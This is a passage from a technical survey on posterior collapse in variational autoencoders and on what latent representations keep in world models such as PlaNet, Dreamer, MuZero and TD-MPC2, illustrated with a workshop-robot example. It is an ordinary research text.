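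Dai and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders, which have no KL term, to see whether depth causes similar trouble in practice. They used networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. As they added layers, reconstruction error on the training data fell at first and then rose. A deeper network can represent anything the shallower ones can, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the rise. Convolutional and residual networks showed the same pattern, although the skip connections in residual networks usually make deep networks easier to train. The matching VAEs always reconstructed worse than the autoencoders.

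Poor reconstruction then leads to collapse by raising the noise level. If the model learns σ², the best value is its average squared reconstruction error, so a network that cannot reconstruct its input learns a high σ², which reduces the weight of the reconstruction term. Dai and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of decoders, there is a finite noise level above which matching the prior and outputting the average image gives a lower loss than using the latents. In VAEs trained on CelebA, deeper networks had larger reconstruction errors and more latents with s near 1.

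Dai and colleagues suggest remedies that would improve any deep autoencoder, such as better architectures, initialisation and training procedures. Their autoencoder experiments are good evidence that the initial failure can occur without the KL term. The experiments do not show that the networks had reached true local minima, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that some may have been on plateaus, where training barely progresses.

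### Latents that the likelihood cannot identify

Wang, Blei and Cunningham consider only the decoder in *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023, first released in 2021). If p(x|z) is the same for every value of z, observing x gives no information about z, and the latent is non-identifiable. The true posterior then equals the prior, as in the coding argument of Chen and colleagues, so even a perfect encoder can only output the prior.

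They prove that the posterior cannot collapse if the likelihood is injective, meaning that different latent values always give different distributions over observations. To ensure this, they build the decoder from Brenier maps, which are gradients of convex functions, and represent the convex functions with a special type of neural network. In one dimension, the gradient of a strictly convex function always increases, so no two inputs can give the same output.

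The theorem rules out exact collapse but sets no useful minimum on how much information the latent carries. If a decoder outputs 0.001z with noise of variance 1, the map is injective, but the latent carries only about 0.0000005 nats. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) reports that the injective model still suffered from collapse in experiments, so it requires the decoder's output to change by at least L times the change in the latent. With L = 1 in the one-dimensional example, the latent carries at least ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 nats. The researchers could control how far the posterior stayed from the prior by increasing L.

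The computation that both methods require grows with the square of the number of parameters, whereas an ordinary VAE's grows in proportion to it, so *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* predicts that they will be hard to scale. A minimum L also forces every latent to affect the output, including unnecessary ones.

### Unequal variances

Demisse (2026) combines two causes, the first of which concerns the encoder's standard deviation, s. The KL term pushes s towards 1 with a strength of 1/s − s, which is 0.21 at s = 0.9 and 0.02 at s = 0.99. The reconstruction term normally pushes the other way, because noise in the latent makes reconstruction harder. But if the decoder hardly uses the latent, the reconstruction gradient may fade faster than the KL gradient as s approaches 1. If it shrinks with the square of 1 − s, for example, it falls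 100-fold between s = 0.9 and s = 0.99, while the KL gradient falls about tenfold. Beyond some point, s can only drift to 1. According to Demisse, autoregressive decoders behave this way.

The second cause is sampling, which discards some of what the encoder computes. As s rises, the added noise obscures the encoder's mean, so the latent helps the decoder less and the reconstruction gradient weakens further. In a standard VAE on MNIST, the values of s split into two groups, one near 1 and one much lower. Demisse regards this split as both a sign and a cause of collapse.

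The proposed method, λ-VAE, reduces the noise that reaches the decoder. The decoder receives the encoder's mean plus noise with standard deviation s^λ, where λ is an exponent unrelated to the data variance above. The KL term still uses s. If s = 0.5 and λ = 2, the decoder's noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. Each latent has its own exponent, and the method tends to bring the latents' variances closer together. At its strongest reported setting on MNIST, it raised the number of active latents from 14 to 29 of 30. With an autoregressive decoder on CIFAR-10, the standard model had 378 inactive latents out of 512 and the λ-VAE had none.

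The likelihood scores are harder to interpret because the modified objective is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the likelihood. The bound requires the same distribution in the reconstruction and KL terms, but in the example above, the KL term is about 0.6 nats smaller than it would be for the distribution the decoder actually samples from. Demisse also found that the strongest setting on Omniglot gave sharp reconstructions but poor images when the latents came from the prior, because the encoder's outputs had drifted away from the prior. A milder setting avoided most of this problem and still had 29 of 30 latents active.

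The linear model gives a reason to doubt that unequal variances are themselves the problem. In that model, the encoder's best variance is s² = σ²/λ, where λ is the data variance. For the three directions in the table with σ² = 0.5, this gives s of about 0.35, 0.71 and 1. These values differ because the data varies more in some directions than in others. Making the encoder variances equal can preserve a weak feature, but it moves the model away from the maximum-likelihood solution.

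### Factor indeterminacy

In *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and Its Implications for Data Representation*, Peeters (2026) connects collapse to a much older dispute in psychology. Charles Spearman tried to infer a general intelligence factor from correlated school results. In a review of Spearman's 1927 book, Edwin Wilson objected that several different factors could be this general factor. The common factor model describes p observed variables using m shared factors and p separate noise terms. It has m + p unknowns for each person but only p observations, so the data cannot determine the factors exactly even if all its parameters are known.

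The indeterminacy shrinks as the number of relevant measurements grows. If a factor has variance 1 and each test measures it with independent noise of variance 1, the posterior variance is 0.5 after one test and 0.01 after 99. Peeters proves a general version of this for an unlimited number of variables that fit the model.

Peeters concludes from this that posterior collapse reflects factor indeterminacy and is a pervasive feature of deep generative models, not a product of how people train them. The comparison helps explain why a latent can remain uncertain, but not why one becomes inactive. In the example, the posterior is still broad after a single test, but the latent carries 0.35 nats. Peeters also assumes that the matrix linking factors to observations has full rank, so every factor affects the observations and the posterior can never exactly equal the prior. The results of He and colleagues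 also count against the claim about training. They changed only the order and number of updates, and the number of active latents on Yahoo rose from zero to eight.

### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Non-identifiability is compatible with all three diagnoses from 2019. It describes a decoder that no longer responds to a latent, and the three diagnoses explain how training may produce such a decoder. In the linear model, for instance, a direction below the threshold gets a weight of zero, which makes its latent non-identifiable.

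The accounts based on noise and on poor local minima are also compatible. Lucas and colleagues explain why high noise makes latents inactive, and Dai and colleagues explain why the noise may stay high even when training can reduce it. This might be why the starting value of σ² mattered so much in the deep models, although neither paper tested this.

The lagging-encoder account conflicts with the linear analysis only if one treats lag as the sole cause of collapse. Collapse can occur even with a perfect encoder, so lag isn't necessary for it, but lag may still contribute in text models, whose decoders predict words and have no σ² to set too high. On Yelp, the model with active latents also fitted the data better than the language model without latents, so ordinary training had missed a better solution. The Yahoo result without annealing is closer to what Chen and colleagues describe, since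 the active latents there did not improve the likelihood.

### When annealing and free bits should fail

Annealing temporarily lowers the threshold for a latent to carry information. In the linear model, multiplying the KL term by a weight β changes this threshold from σ² to βσ². With σ² = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the direction with λ = 0.2 is above the threshold and carries 0.69 nats. When β returns to 1, the direction falls below the threshold and its latent becomes inactive again. Lucas and colleagues saw the same pattern in deep models with a fixed σ², where annealing reduced collapse during the early epochs but not at the end. Models that learned σ² during annealing reached a lower σ² and finished with fewer collapsed latents.

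If a lagging encoder is the cause, slower annealing should help, because it gives the encoder more time to catch up. On Yahoo, He and colleagues found no active latents when the weight rose from 0 to 1 over 30,000 updates, and 12 when it rose over 100,000. The slower schedule also lowered the negative log-likelihood from 328.4 to 327.5.

If a deep network is stuck, the schedule for the KL weight should make little difference. Dai and colleagues note that a network that reconstructs badly without the KL term will not do better when the term is added back. At a fully collapsed solution, the gradients of the reconstruction and KL terms are both zero, so changing the KL weight has no effect.

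To test these predictions, one can first train the same network as an ordinary autoencoder and see whether it reconstructs well. If it does, and a slower schedule then keeps the latent informative, this suggests that the encoder was lagging. If the latent becomes uninformative again at every speed, this suggests that the final objective favours an empty latent.

Free bits differs because its allowance lasts until the end of training. With a floor of 0.5 nats on a separate latent, the linear model can keep the direction with λ = 0.2. This reduces the reconstruction loss by only 0.13 nats, so the true lower bound becomes 0.37 nats worse, which may be worthwhile if the feature is a warning light. A floor shared by all the latents does not have this effect. The two stronger directions already use 1.39 nats, so a shared floor of 1 nat changes nothing and the model still ignores the weak direction.

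Under the other accounts, a floor should fail whenever the decoder has stopped responding to the latent, because the encoder then gets no useful gradient below the floor. A floor should therefore work best from the start of training, before a lagging encoder has led the decoder to ignore the latent. It cannot repair a deep network that reconstructs badly for other reasons. Demisse also objects that a floor ignores how certain the encoder is about each latent, which is why λ-VAE sets its exponents separately.

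## Recurrent world models whose memory can replace the latent, 2018 to 2025

In sequence models such as the VRNN, a recurrent memory can carry information that the latent would otherwise hold. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues took account of this when they designed the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), the world model of their agent PlaNet, in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). The first three Dreamer agents (2019 to 2023) kept the RSSM but changed its latents and training loss. Dreamer 4 replaced it in 2025.

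### The parts of the RSSM

The RSSM divides the model's state into a deterministic memory, h_t, and a stochastic latent, z_t. A recurrent network computes the memory from the previous memory, latent and action:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

This step involves no sampling, so the same inputs always give the same memory. Another network turns the memory into the prior, a forecast of the latent made before the new frame x_t arrives:

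p(z_t | h_t)

Once the frame arrives, the encoder combines it with the memory to produce the posterior:

q(z_t | h_t, x_t)

The decoder and the reward head then predict the frame and the reward r_t, each from the memory and the latent together:

p(x_t | h_t, z_t) and p(r_t | h_t, z_t)

At each step, the training loss is the sum of the decoder's error, the reward head's error and the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. During a rollout the model receives no new frames, so it samples each latent from the prior and feeds it back into the memory.

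PlaNet's memory holds 200 numbers, and its latent holds 30 Gaussian variables. The agent chooses actions by planning, without a learned policy. At every step it samples 1,000 sequences of 12 actions, predicts their rewards with rollouts, and fits a new sampling distribution to the best 100. After ten rounds of this, it carries out the first action.

### What the memory can take over

Suppose the workshop robot first sees the warning light at step 10 of a 50-step sequence. The memory can't predict whether the light is on, so recording it in the latent adds 0.693 nats to the KL term. From step 11 the memory holds this information, the prior predicts it correctly, and the KL term falls back to zero. If nothing else is unpredictable, the average over the sequence is only 0.014 nats per step, even though the model has kept all the information it needs. A latent that usually matches its prior is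 therefore normal in an RSSM.

The failure occurs when the latent also matches its prior at step 10. The decoder can still draw the walls and the robot from the memory, and it can draw the lamp at half brightness to limit its error. Information about the light never enters the memory, because frames reach the memory only through the latent. Hafner and colleagues required all information about the observations to pass through the encoder's sampling step, because otherwise the model would have a deterministic shortcut from the input to the reconstruction. The VRNN has such a shortcut, because its memory reads each frame directly.

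The restriction makes an empty latent much more damaging to the training score. If every latent in an RSSM were empty, the memory would contain only past actions, which would be enough only if the starting state and the actions determined everything that followed. But the restriction applies to observations as a whole, so the latent can pass on the robot's position and leave out the light.

The memory also makes inactive latents harder to detect. Both the prior and the posterior depend on h_t, so a latent that only copies a number from the memory has a mean that varies from frame to frame. It counts as active under the threshold of Burda and colleagues, even though its KL term is zero and the current frame adds no information to it.

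### Why PlaNet needs both paths

Without the deterministic memory, everything the model remembers must pass through random sampling at every time step. Suppose a purely stochastic model stores the light as +0.5 for on and −0.5 for off, and each step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After 50 steps, the accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, and the stored value has the wrong sign about 24% of the time. Hafner and colleagues note that the model could in theory learn to set the noise to zero for some parts of the state, but that training may not find this solution. One of their tasks, in which a cart has to swing up a pole, clearly requires memory because the cart can roll out of the camera's view.

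"Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels" compared the RSSM with a purely deterministic recurrent network and a purely stochastic state-space model on six simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each. The deterministic and stochastic paths both mattered on every task, and without the stochastic path the agent did not learn at all. The paper shows this comparison as learning curves and gives final scores only for the full agent. After 1,000 episodes, those scores ranged from 662 for a running cheetah to 951 for a walking robot. The same planner scored 656 and 994 on those two tasks when it used the true simulator instead of a learned model.

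The deterministic model may have failed because the agent sees only part of each starting state, which makes the tasks look random to it. A deterministic model can predict only one future, and a planner can easily exploit its errors. Hafner and colleagues also suggest that noise in the rollouts may give the planner a safety margin.

These scores measure whole agents rather than their latents. Still, an RSSM with empty latents would have had to plan without information from its observations, so the full agent's scores suggest that its latents carried much of what the tasks required. Hafner and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing a trained model and fitting small networks to recover the simulator's true positions and velocities from the model's state. Most of this information was present, and the model could predict it further ahead than the 12-step planning horizon.

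### PlaNet's free nats

PlaNet replaces the KL term at each step with max(3, KL), a version of free bits with an allowance of 3 nats, or about 4.3 bits. The encoder can therefore record the warning light without penalty if little else in the frame is unexpected. But all 30 latents share the allowance, so it does not protect a weak feature when stronger ones have already used it up, as in the linear example of the previous section.

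The floor can also weaken the predictor. Only the KL term trains the predictor, and it provides no gradient while it is below 3 nats. Suppose the latent has recorded the light, and the predictor gives the arm a 50% chance of sweeping whether the light is on or off. The KL term is then 0.693 nats whether the arm sweeps or stays still. If everything else in the frame is predictable, the total remains below the floor, and the predictor gets no gradient to learn the connection between the light and the arm. The method meant to keep latents informative would then have caused the predictor to ignore one. This follows from the formula and is not a reported result. In practice, other unpredicted events may raise the total above 3 nats, and the predictor then trains on all of them, including the arm.

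An earlier version of PlaNet also used latent overshooting, which trains forecasts made several steps ahead to match the later posteriors. Hafner and colleagues stopped the gradient into the posteriors so that the forecasts moved towards the better-informed posteriors and not the reverse. Latent overshooting substantially improved other models they tried but slightly reduced the RSSM's scores, and the final agent does not use it.

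### KL balancing in DreamerV2

The first Dreamer agent kept PlaNet's world model with Gaussian latents but learned a policy from its rollouts. Its successor, DreamerV2, introduced two changes that bear on unused latents. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, begin from the two effects of the KL term: it trains the prior to forecast the posterior, and it pulls the posterior towards the prior. Early in training the prior is poor, so the pull on the posterior drags good information towards bad forecasts. Their remedy, KL balancing, divides the term in two:

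0.8 · KL(sg(q) ‖ p) + 0.2 · KL(q ‖ sg(p))

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat the enclosed distribution as a constant. KL(sg(q) ‖ p) therefore trains the prior towards the posterior, and KL(q ‖ sg(p)) trains the posterior towards the prior. The loss has the same value as before, and only its gradients change. The two terms do not fully separate the training of the prior from that of the posterior, because the prior depends on the memory and therefore on earlier latents, which KL(sg(q) ‖ p) can still alter.

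If the posterior gives a two-valued latent a 0.9 probability of being "on" and the prior gives it 0.5, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats. With the ordinary KL term, the gradient on the log-odds is 0.40 for the prior and 0.20 for the posterior, a ratio of two to one. KL balancing changes these to 0.32 and 0.04, a ratio of eight to one.

If the latent records the arm, the prior can learn to forecast it from the light, and the KL term shrinks without any loss of information. If the latent records the light itself, the prior can't do better than a forecast of 0.5. The pulls on the prior from frames with the light on and off cancel out, but the posterior is still pulled towards 0.5 every time. KL balancing therefore helps with an unpredictable event only by weakening the pull on the posterior, which has the same effect on the encoder as multiplying the KL term by 0.2 with the prior held fixed. On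 Atari video games, DreamerV2 also multiplies the whole term by 0.1, which reduces the encoder's weight to 0.02.

Hafner and colleagues removed one part of the agent at a time and retrained it on 55 Atari games. They scored each game as a fraction of the human world record, capped at 1:

| Version of DreamerV2 | Average score | Games on which the full version was better / worse / tied |
|---|---|---|
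| Full version | 0.25 | – |
| No reward gradients into the world model's state | 0.24 | 22 / 15 / 18 |
| Gaussian instead of discrete latents | 0.19 | 42 / 8 / 5 |
| No KL balancing | 0.16 | 44 / 6 / 5 |
| No image gradients into the world model's state | 0.01 | 51 / 3 / 1 |

Both changes clearly improved play, but stopping the image-reconstruction gradients hurt the score most, reducing it to almost nothing. A weaker pull on the encoder is not enough unless training also rewards storing information.

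Reconstruction rewards only information that reduces pixel error. DreamerV2 did worse than the model-free agents on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect the reason is that the ball, the most important object in the game, occupies a single pixel. DreamerV2's decoder assumes noise of variance 1, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, leaving out that pixel raises the loss by at most about 0.5 nats per frame.

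### Whether discrete latents prevent collapse

DreamerV2's other change was to replace the 30 Gaussian latents with 32 categorical ones, each of which takes one of 32 values. Together they can hold up to 32 × ln 32, or about 111 nats. These latents can still collapse. The KL term of a VQ-VAE is constant only because its prior is fixed and uniform and its encoder always picks one code with certainty, whereas DreamerV2 learns its prior and samples from the probabilities its encoder outputs. If the encoder gives all 32 values equal probability for every frame, and the prior does the same, the KL term is zero and the latent is inactive.

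There is a better argument that discrete latents make collapse less likely. A light that is either on or off gives the latent two clusters of values. Suppose a Gaussian latent records them at +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best single Gaussian prior has to cover both clusters, and the KL term is then 1.42 nats. A categorical prior can give each of two values a probability of one half, which lowers the KL term to 0.693 nats for the same information. Hafner and colleagues make a similar point about priors in one of their four hypotheses for why categorical latents scored better. The others are that sparse codes generalise better, that categorical latents may be easier to optimise, and that they suit sudden changes such as entering a new room. They state that they do not know the reason, and their ablation compares game scores without measuring how much information the latents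 carry.

DreamerV3, the next version of Dreamer, is strong evidence against the claim. It kept the categorical latents but added free bits specifically to prevent a solution in which the latents are trivial to predict and contain no information about the input.

### The two clipped losses of DreamerV3

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, wanted an agent that could learn very different tasks with the same settings. Earlier agents had needed a different KL weight for each type of environment. Detailed 3D scenes contain much that is irrelevant to control and call for a strong penalty, whereas in simple games a single pixel may matter and a strong penalty can remove it. As *HarmonyDream* (2023) describes, DreamerV3 combines KL balancing with free bits. It has a dynamics loss and a representation loss:

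L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p))

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

The dynamics loss moves the prior and has a weight of 1, while the representation loss moves the posterior and has a weight of 0.1. A prediction loss, also with a weight of 1, covers the observation, the reward and whether the episode continues. The version published in *Nature*, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), gives the same weights and the same floor of 1 nat.

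When the KL is below 1 nat, only the prediction loss trains the model, so recording the warning light in an otherwise predictable frame adds no penalty. If other surprises have already raised the KL to 1 nat, recording the light adds 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.07 nats, to the encoder's loss. In the previous section's linear model, the light had a data variance of 0.45, below the threshold of 1 set by a decoder variance of 1 and a full KL penalty, so the model dropped it. A weight of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.1, and the latent then keeps about 0.75 nats.

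DreamerV3's floor still applies to all 32 latents together, and it can stop the predictor from learning, although over a smaller range than in PlaNet. If two latents each record the arm, and the prior gives each recorded value a 50% chance, the divergence is 1.39 nats. This is below PlaNet's floor but above DreamerV3's, so only DreamerV3's predictor receives a gradient.

DreamerV3 also mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into every categorical prior and posterior. Hafner and colleagues had seen sudden spikes in the KL losses, which can occur when the prior gives almost no probability to the value the encoder picks. With the mixture, no value has a probability below about 0.0003, and the divergence of a single latent cannot exceed about 8 nats. The divergence can still fall to zero, so the mixture does not prevent an inactive latent.

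In ablations on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that the KL objective contributed the most on average of all the techniques they had added for robustness, although each technique was critical on some tasks and made little difference on others. They ablated the KL objective as a whole, so the results do not show how much of the benefit came from the free bits and how much from the unequal weights. Stopping the reconstruction gradients again did far more damage than stopping those from reward and value prediction. In the Dreamer line up to this point, then, reconstruction supplies the information in the latents, and the changes to the KL term mainly keep training from removing it.

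### Dreamer 4 without the KL term

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which trains its encoder and its predictor in separate stages. It has no recurrent memory and no KL term between a posterior and a prior over its latents. The first stage trains a tokenizer, a transformer that compresses each video frame into a small set of numbers between −1 and 1 and reconstructs the frame from them. The tokenizer's loss combines the squared pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity. Training hides a random share of each image, up to 90%, so the latents also have to represent parts of the scene that the encoder must infer.

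They then freeze the tokenizer and train a second transformer to predict its latents. For each frame, they mix the true latent z¹ with random noise z⁰:

z̃ = (1 − τ) z⁰ + τ z¹

The predictor receives this mixture, the noise setting τ, the actions and the similarly noised latents of earlier frames, and must recover z¹. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in four steps. A further loss term trains it to take such large steps accurately. Dreamer 4 learned from recorded play alone to obtain diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

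Posterior collapse in the strict sense cannot happen in this design, because no loss term pulls the latents towards a prior. Training the predictor can't empty them to make prediction easier either, since the tokenizer is frozen by then. But if the light hardly affects the reconstruction loss, the tokenizer may still leave it out of the latents, and later training cannot put it back. Dreamer 4 learns to predict rewards only after the tokenizer is frozen, so even if the arm had hit the robot many times, the encoder could not learn from those hits to record the light.

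The predictor may also ignore a latent that does record the light. When τ is 0, the input for the new frame is pure noise, so only the earlier frames and the actions can show whether the arm is about to sweep. When τ is 0.9, the input already shows most of the new frame. Hafner and colleagues weight the loss by 0.9τ + 0.1 because they found that high noise levels provide less learning signal, so the weight is only 0.1 in the first case and 0.91 in the second. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that the predictor uses the light. However, Dreamer 4 simulates object interactions in *Minecraft* accurately, which suggests that it generally uses its history and actions well.

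### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

An RSSM can have informative latents and still produce misleading rollouts. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied how errors build up in RSSMs with Gaussian and with categorical latents, on four simulated control tasks with five training runs each. They wanted to know whether the model itself can be used to detect when its rollouts have become unreliable.

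The usual way to estimate this is to train several predictors and measure how much they disagree. Berger and colleagues trained five to predict the next latent. They then ran 50-step rollouts from the starting states where the five agreed most and from those where they agreed least. They also trained a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latents, so that they could compare each rollout with what the simulator did under the same actions.

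Errors in body position grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, while in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level, even as the errors grew. The same pattern appeared with Gaussian and categorical latents. When a comparison model that worked directly on body positions started from an unfamiliar state, its predictions became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the error was detectable.

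Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, a region of latent space that the rollouts drift towards. When they plotted the latents in two dimensions, rollouts from unfamiliar states moved towards paths common in training. In the workshop, a rollout that begins with the robot tipping over might turn into an ordinary safe crossing within a few steps. All five predictors are accurate on ordinary crossings, so they agree. The predicted reward is also too high, because a trained agent's most familiar states tend to be the ones in which it does well. Berger and colleagues found that rollouts systematically overestimated reward, whereas one-step predictions from states updated with real observations were accurate.

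This failure differs from an inactive latent. In the RSSMs that Berger and colleagues tested, the latents did respond to observations, and the initially large errors from unfamiliar states shrank when the model received new frames. The failure appears when the frames stop and the prior has to predict without them. A model with an attractor can have a healthy KL term and active latents throughout, because training computes both from states that real frames have just corrected.

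The evidence for the growing error is stronger than the evidence for its cause. The position decoder is imperfect, but it was accurate on familiar states when the model received observations, so it can't account for most of the later error. Some of the fall in disagreement may be a selection effect, since states chosen for unusually high disagreement tend to be followed by less extreme ones. Selection does not explain why disagreement also stayed flat from familiar states while the error grew. Berger and colleagues describe the attractor plots as qualitative observations and have no formal account of the mechanism. They included categorical latents and KL balancing but left out most of the other changes made in DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, so the size of the effect in a complete DreamerV3 agent is unknown.

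They suspect that VAE-based latent dynamics cause the problem and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not remove it. The PlaNet paper had already identified a related weakness: the KL term trains the prior only on single steps from well-informed states, while planning relies on long chains of the prior's own predictions. Latent overshooting addressed this mismatch, but Hafner and colleagues judged it by the agent's scores, which would not show whether it also reduces the drift.

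## Active latents that leave out what the task needs, from 2018

A latent can respond strongly to every frame and still leave out the one object the agent needs. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber noticed this in the system they built for *World Models* (2018, not the 2026 survey of the same name). Their agent had a VAE that compressed each frame separately, a recurrent network that predicted the next latent, and a small controller. They trained the VAE first, on frames recorded while the agent acted at random.

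In the shooting game Doom, the VAE reproduced detailed brick patterns on the side walls that were irrelevant to the task. In a car-racing game, it failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that unsupervised learning cannot, by definition, identify what will be useful for a task. They suggested that training the VAE together with a network that predicts rewards might make it focus on the relevant parts of the image, but that it might then need retraining for each new task.

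Both agents solved their games despite these omissions. The racing agent averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to solve the game. In Doom, the VAE did not get the number of monsters right, yet the agent survived for 1,092 time steps on average, above the required 750. The two observations come from separate encoders trained on different games, so they don't show that wall texture displaced road tiles.

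### What a small object is worth in pixels

The usual training loss can still favour wall texture over a small object. For example, an object might appear in half of the 64-by-64 images (the size Ha and Schmidhuber used) and change the brightness of its pixels by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The decoder assumes Gaussian noise of variance 1 for each pixel. The prior is learned, so it can give the object a probability of ½.

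If the latents omit the object, the decoder does best by drawing it at half strength. Each of the object's pixels is then wrong by 0.25 whether the object is there or not, which adds 0.25²/2, or about 0.031 nats, per pixel to the reconstruction loss. A latent that records the object perfectly removes this error but adds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, to the KL term.

| Object | Reconstruction saving | KL cost | Net gain |
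|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 pixels | 0.28 nats | 0.693 nats | −0.41 nats |
| 5 × 5 pixels | 0.78 nats | 0.693 nats | +0.09 nats |
| 6 × 6 pixels | 1.13 nats | 0.693 nats | +0.43 nats |

The model therefore does best by dropping the smallest object. Encoding the object with more noise, and so with less information, doesn't help either, because its total variance of 0.56 is below the threshold of 1 that follows from the linear model of Lucas and colleagues.

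If a faint brick pattern appears in half the frames and changes 1,000 pixels by only 0.1, recording it saves 1.25 nats, so the model keeps it. The calculation does not depend on what either feature does. Shrinking the frame makes the problem worse, because an object 12 pixels wide in a 256-by-256 frame is only 3 pixels wide at 64 by 64.

DreamerV3 gives the representation loss a weight of 0.1, which reduces the penalty for encoding the 3 × 3 object to 0.069 nats, so encoding it lowers the encoder's total loss again. But encoding the bricks still reduces the reconstruction loss more than four times as much as encoding the object does, which matters if the encoder has limited capacity or training stops early.

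### Reconstructing everything

The Dreamer agents up to DreamerV3 reconstruct the whole image and rely on a weak KL penalty to let small details into the latents. The best argument for this approach is that every frame supplies a large training signal, even before the agent earns any reward. The latents may also be useful for unplanned tasks. DreamerV2 played almost no Atari game well when its developers stopped the image gradients. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, likewise say that simply removing reconstruction from Dreamer gives inadequate performance. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026), which announced a Dreamer variant without reconstruction, noted that earlier alternatives had consistently underperformed on challenging benchmarks.

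The main objection is that the training signal grows with an object's area, not with its effect on what happens next. In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial environment called NoisyShape, where a geometric shape appears in front of frames from randomly chosen videos. The agent's actions determine which shape appears, its colour and its size, but its position is random at every step. A good predictor should keep shape, colour and size and ignore position, which carries no information about the future.

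They fitted probes to the latents just after the model received a frame and again after 15 steps of rollout. DreamerV3 encoded position, which the task didn't need, almost exactly, but its information about shape collapsed during the rollout. The encoder was therefore using capacity on position only because it affected the picture. The predictor also contributed to the loss of shape information, because it had to forecast latents that mixed in unpredictable background.

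### Keeping what predicts reward and value

MuZero, an agent that DeepMind introduced in 2019 for board games and Atari, has no image decoder. Training requires its latents to predict rewards, values (the total future reward expected from a state) and the actions its search procedure favours. The idea behind this is value equivalence. For an action a in state s, planning needs the quantity

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

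where r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A model is value-equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same result for every policy and value function under consideration. It can be wrong about everything else. Kim arranges designs along a spectrum from reproducing observations to keeping only task-relevant information, and places MuZero near the task-relevant end, just before models built around causal variables.

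The strength of this approach is that the loss doesn't depend on an object's area. In the workshop, crossing the aisle earns 1 point if the warning light is off and loses 10 if it is on. A model with no information about the light should predict −4.5, and it will be off by 5.5 every time. With a squared-error loss of unit variance, that error adds about 15 nats, even if the light is a single pixel. Encoding the light adds only 0.693 nats, so doing so lowers the total loss.

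TD-MPC2 has no decoder and trains its latents by predicting the next latent, the reward and the value. Predicting the next latent alone would allow the representation to collapse, so the reward and value predictions have to make the latents carry information. According to *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026), TD-MPC2 also depends on data augmentation to prevent collapse. The augmentation is usually a random shift of the image by a few pixels, which can remove a small object.

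Bisimulation applies the same principle to the distances between latents. As Sun and colleagues explain, two states should be close together if they give similar rewards and lead to similar states:

d(s₁, s₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ d(s₁′, s₂′)

Just before the robot crosses, two states that differ only in the warning light both give no reward, so the first term is zero. One step later the rewards are −10 and 1, a difference of 11. If γ is 0.9 and nothing differs afterwards, the distance is 0.9 × 11 = 9.9, and training pushes the two latents apart. States that differ only in the wall colour have a distance of zero, so their latents can merge.

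The rewards in this formula are those the agent earns under its current policy. If the robot never crosses, it earns nothing whether the light is on or off, so the distance between those two states becomes zero. A cautious early policy could therefore erase information that a better policy would need. Sun and colleagues also point out that the guarantee that these distances settle to a unique answer assumes the learned predictor's outputs stay within the set of real states. An unpredictable background can violate this assumption, and bisimulation may then fail to filter out irrelevant details.

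### A hazard that the reward never mentions

Suppose a cable lies across the aisle half the time. Driving over it damages the cable but does not slow the robot, and the designer's reward gives 1 point for each crossing and nothing for waiting. The cable changes neither the reward for crossing nor any later rewards, so the bisimulation distance between the states with and without it is |1 − 1| + 0.9 × 0 = 0. A reward-only model can therefore predict rewards just as well without recording the cable. If the model is variational, recording the cable would add up to 0.693 nats to its loss, so the best solution leaves the cable out. The robot then drives over the cable on half its crossings.

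If the designer later adds a 5-point penalty for damaging the cable, a robot whose latents record the cable can choose to cross only when the aisle is clear, averaging 0.5 points. A robot without that information would average 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 points by always crossing, so it does best to wait and earn nothing. Retraining the controller can't fix this if the encoder stays frozen. Ha and Schmidhuber described this trade-off in 2018.

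By contrast, a reconstruction model would probably have kept the cable if it covered enough pixels. A reward-only model would have kept it if the cable sometimes tangled the wheels and delayed the next crossing. The problem is limited to facts that have no effect on reward in the training data, but a designer may not notice that such a fact is missing until something goes wrong. Kim notes that an exact belief state (the full probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed) is sufficient for any reward defined on those states. A value-equivalent latent is not guaranteed to be sufficient for a new reward.

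### Separating relevant from irrelevant factors

Another approach keeps reconstruction but divides the latents, so that the background is stored apart from what the task needs. Task Informed Abstractions (TIA, 2021) learns two latent models, one for useful signal and one for noise. Denoised MDPs (2022) divides information according to whether the agent can control it and whether it affects reward. Both can use the detailed supervision that pixels provide while the controller reads only the relevant part. In the workshop, the brick pattern could go into one part and the light into the other.

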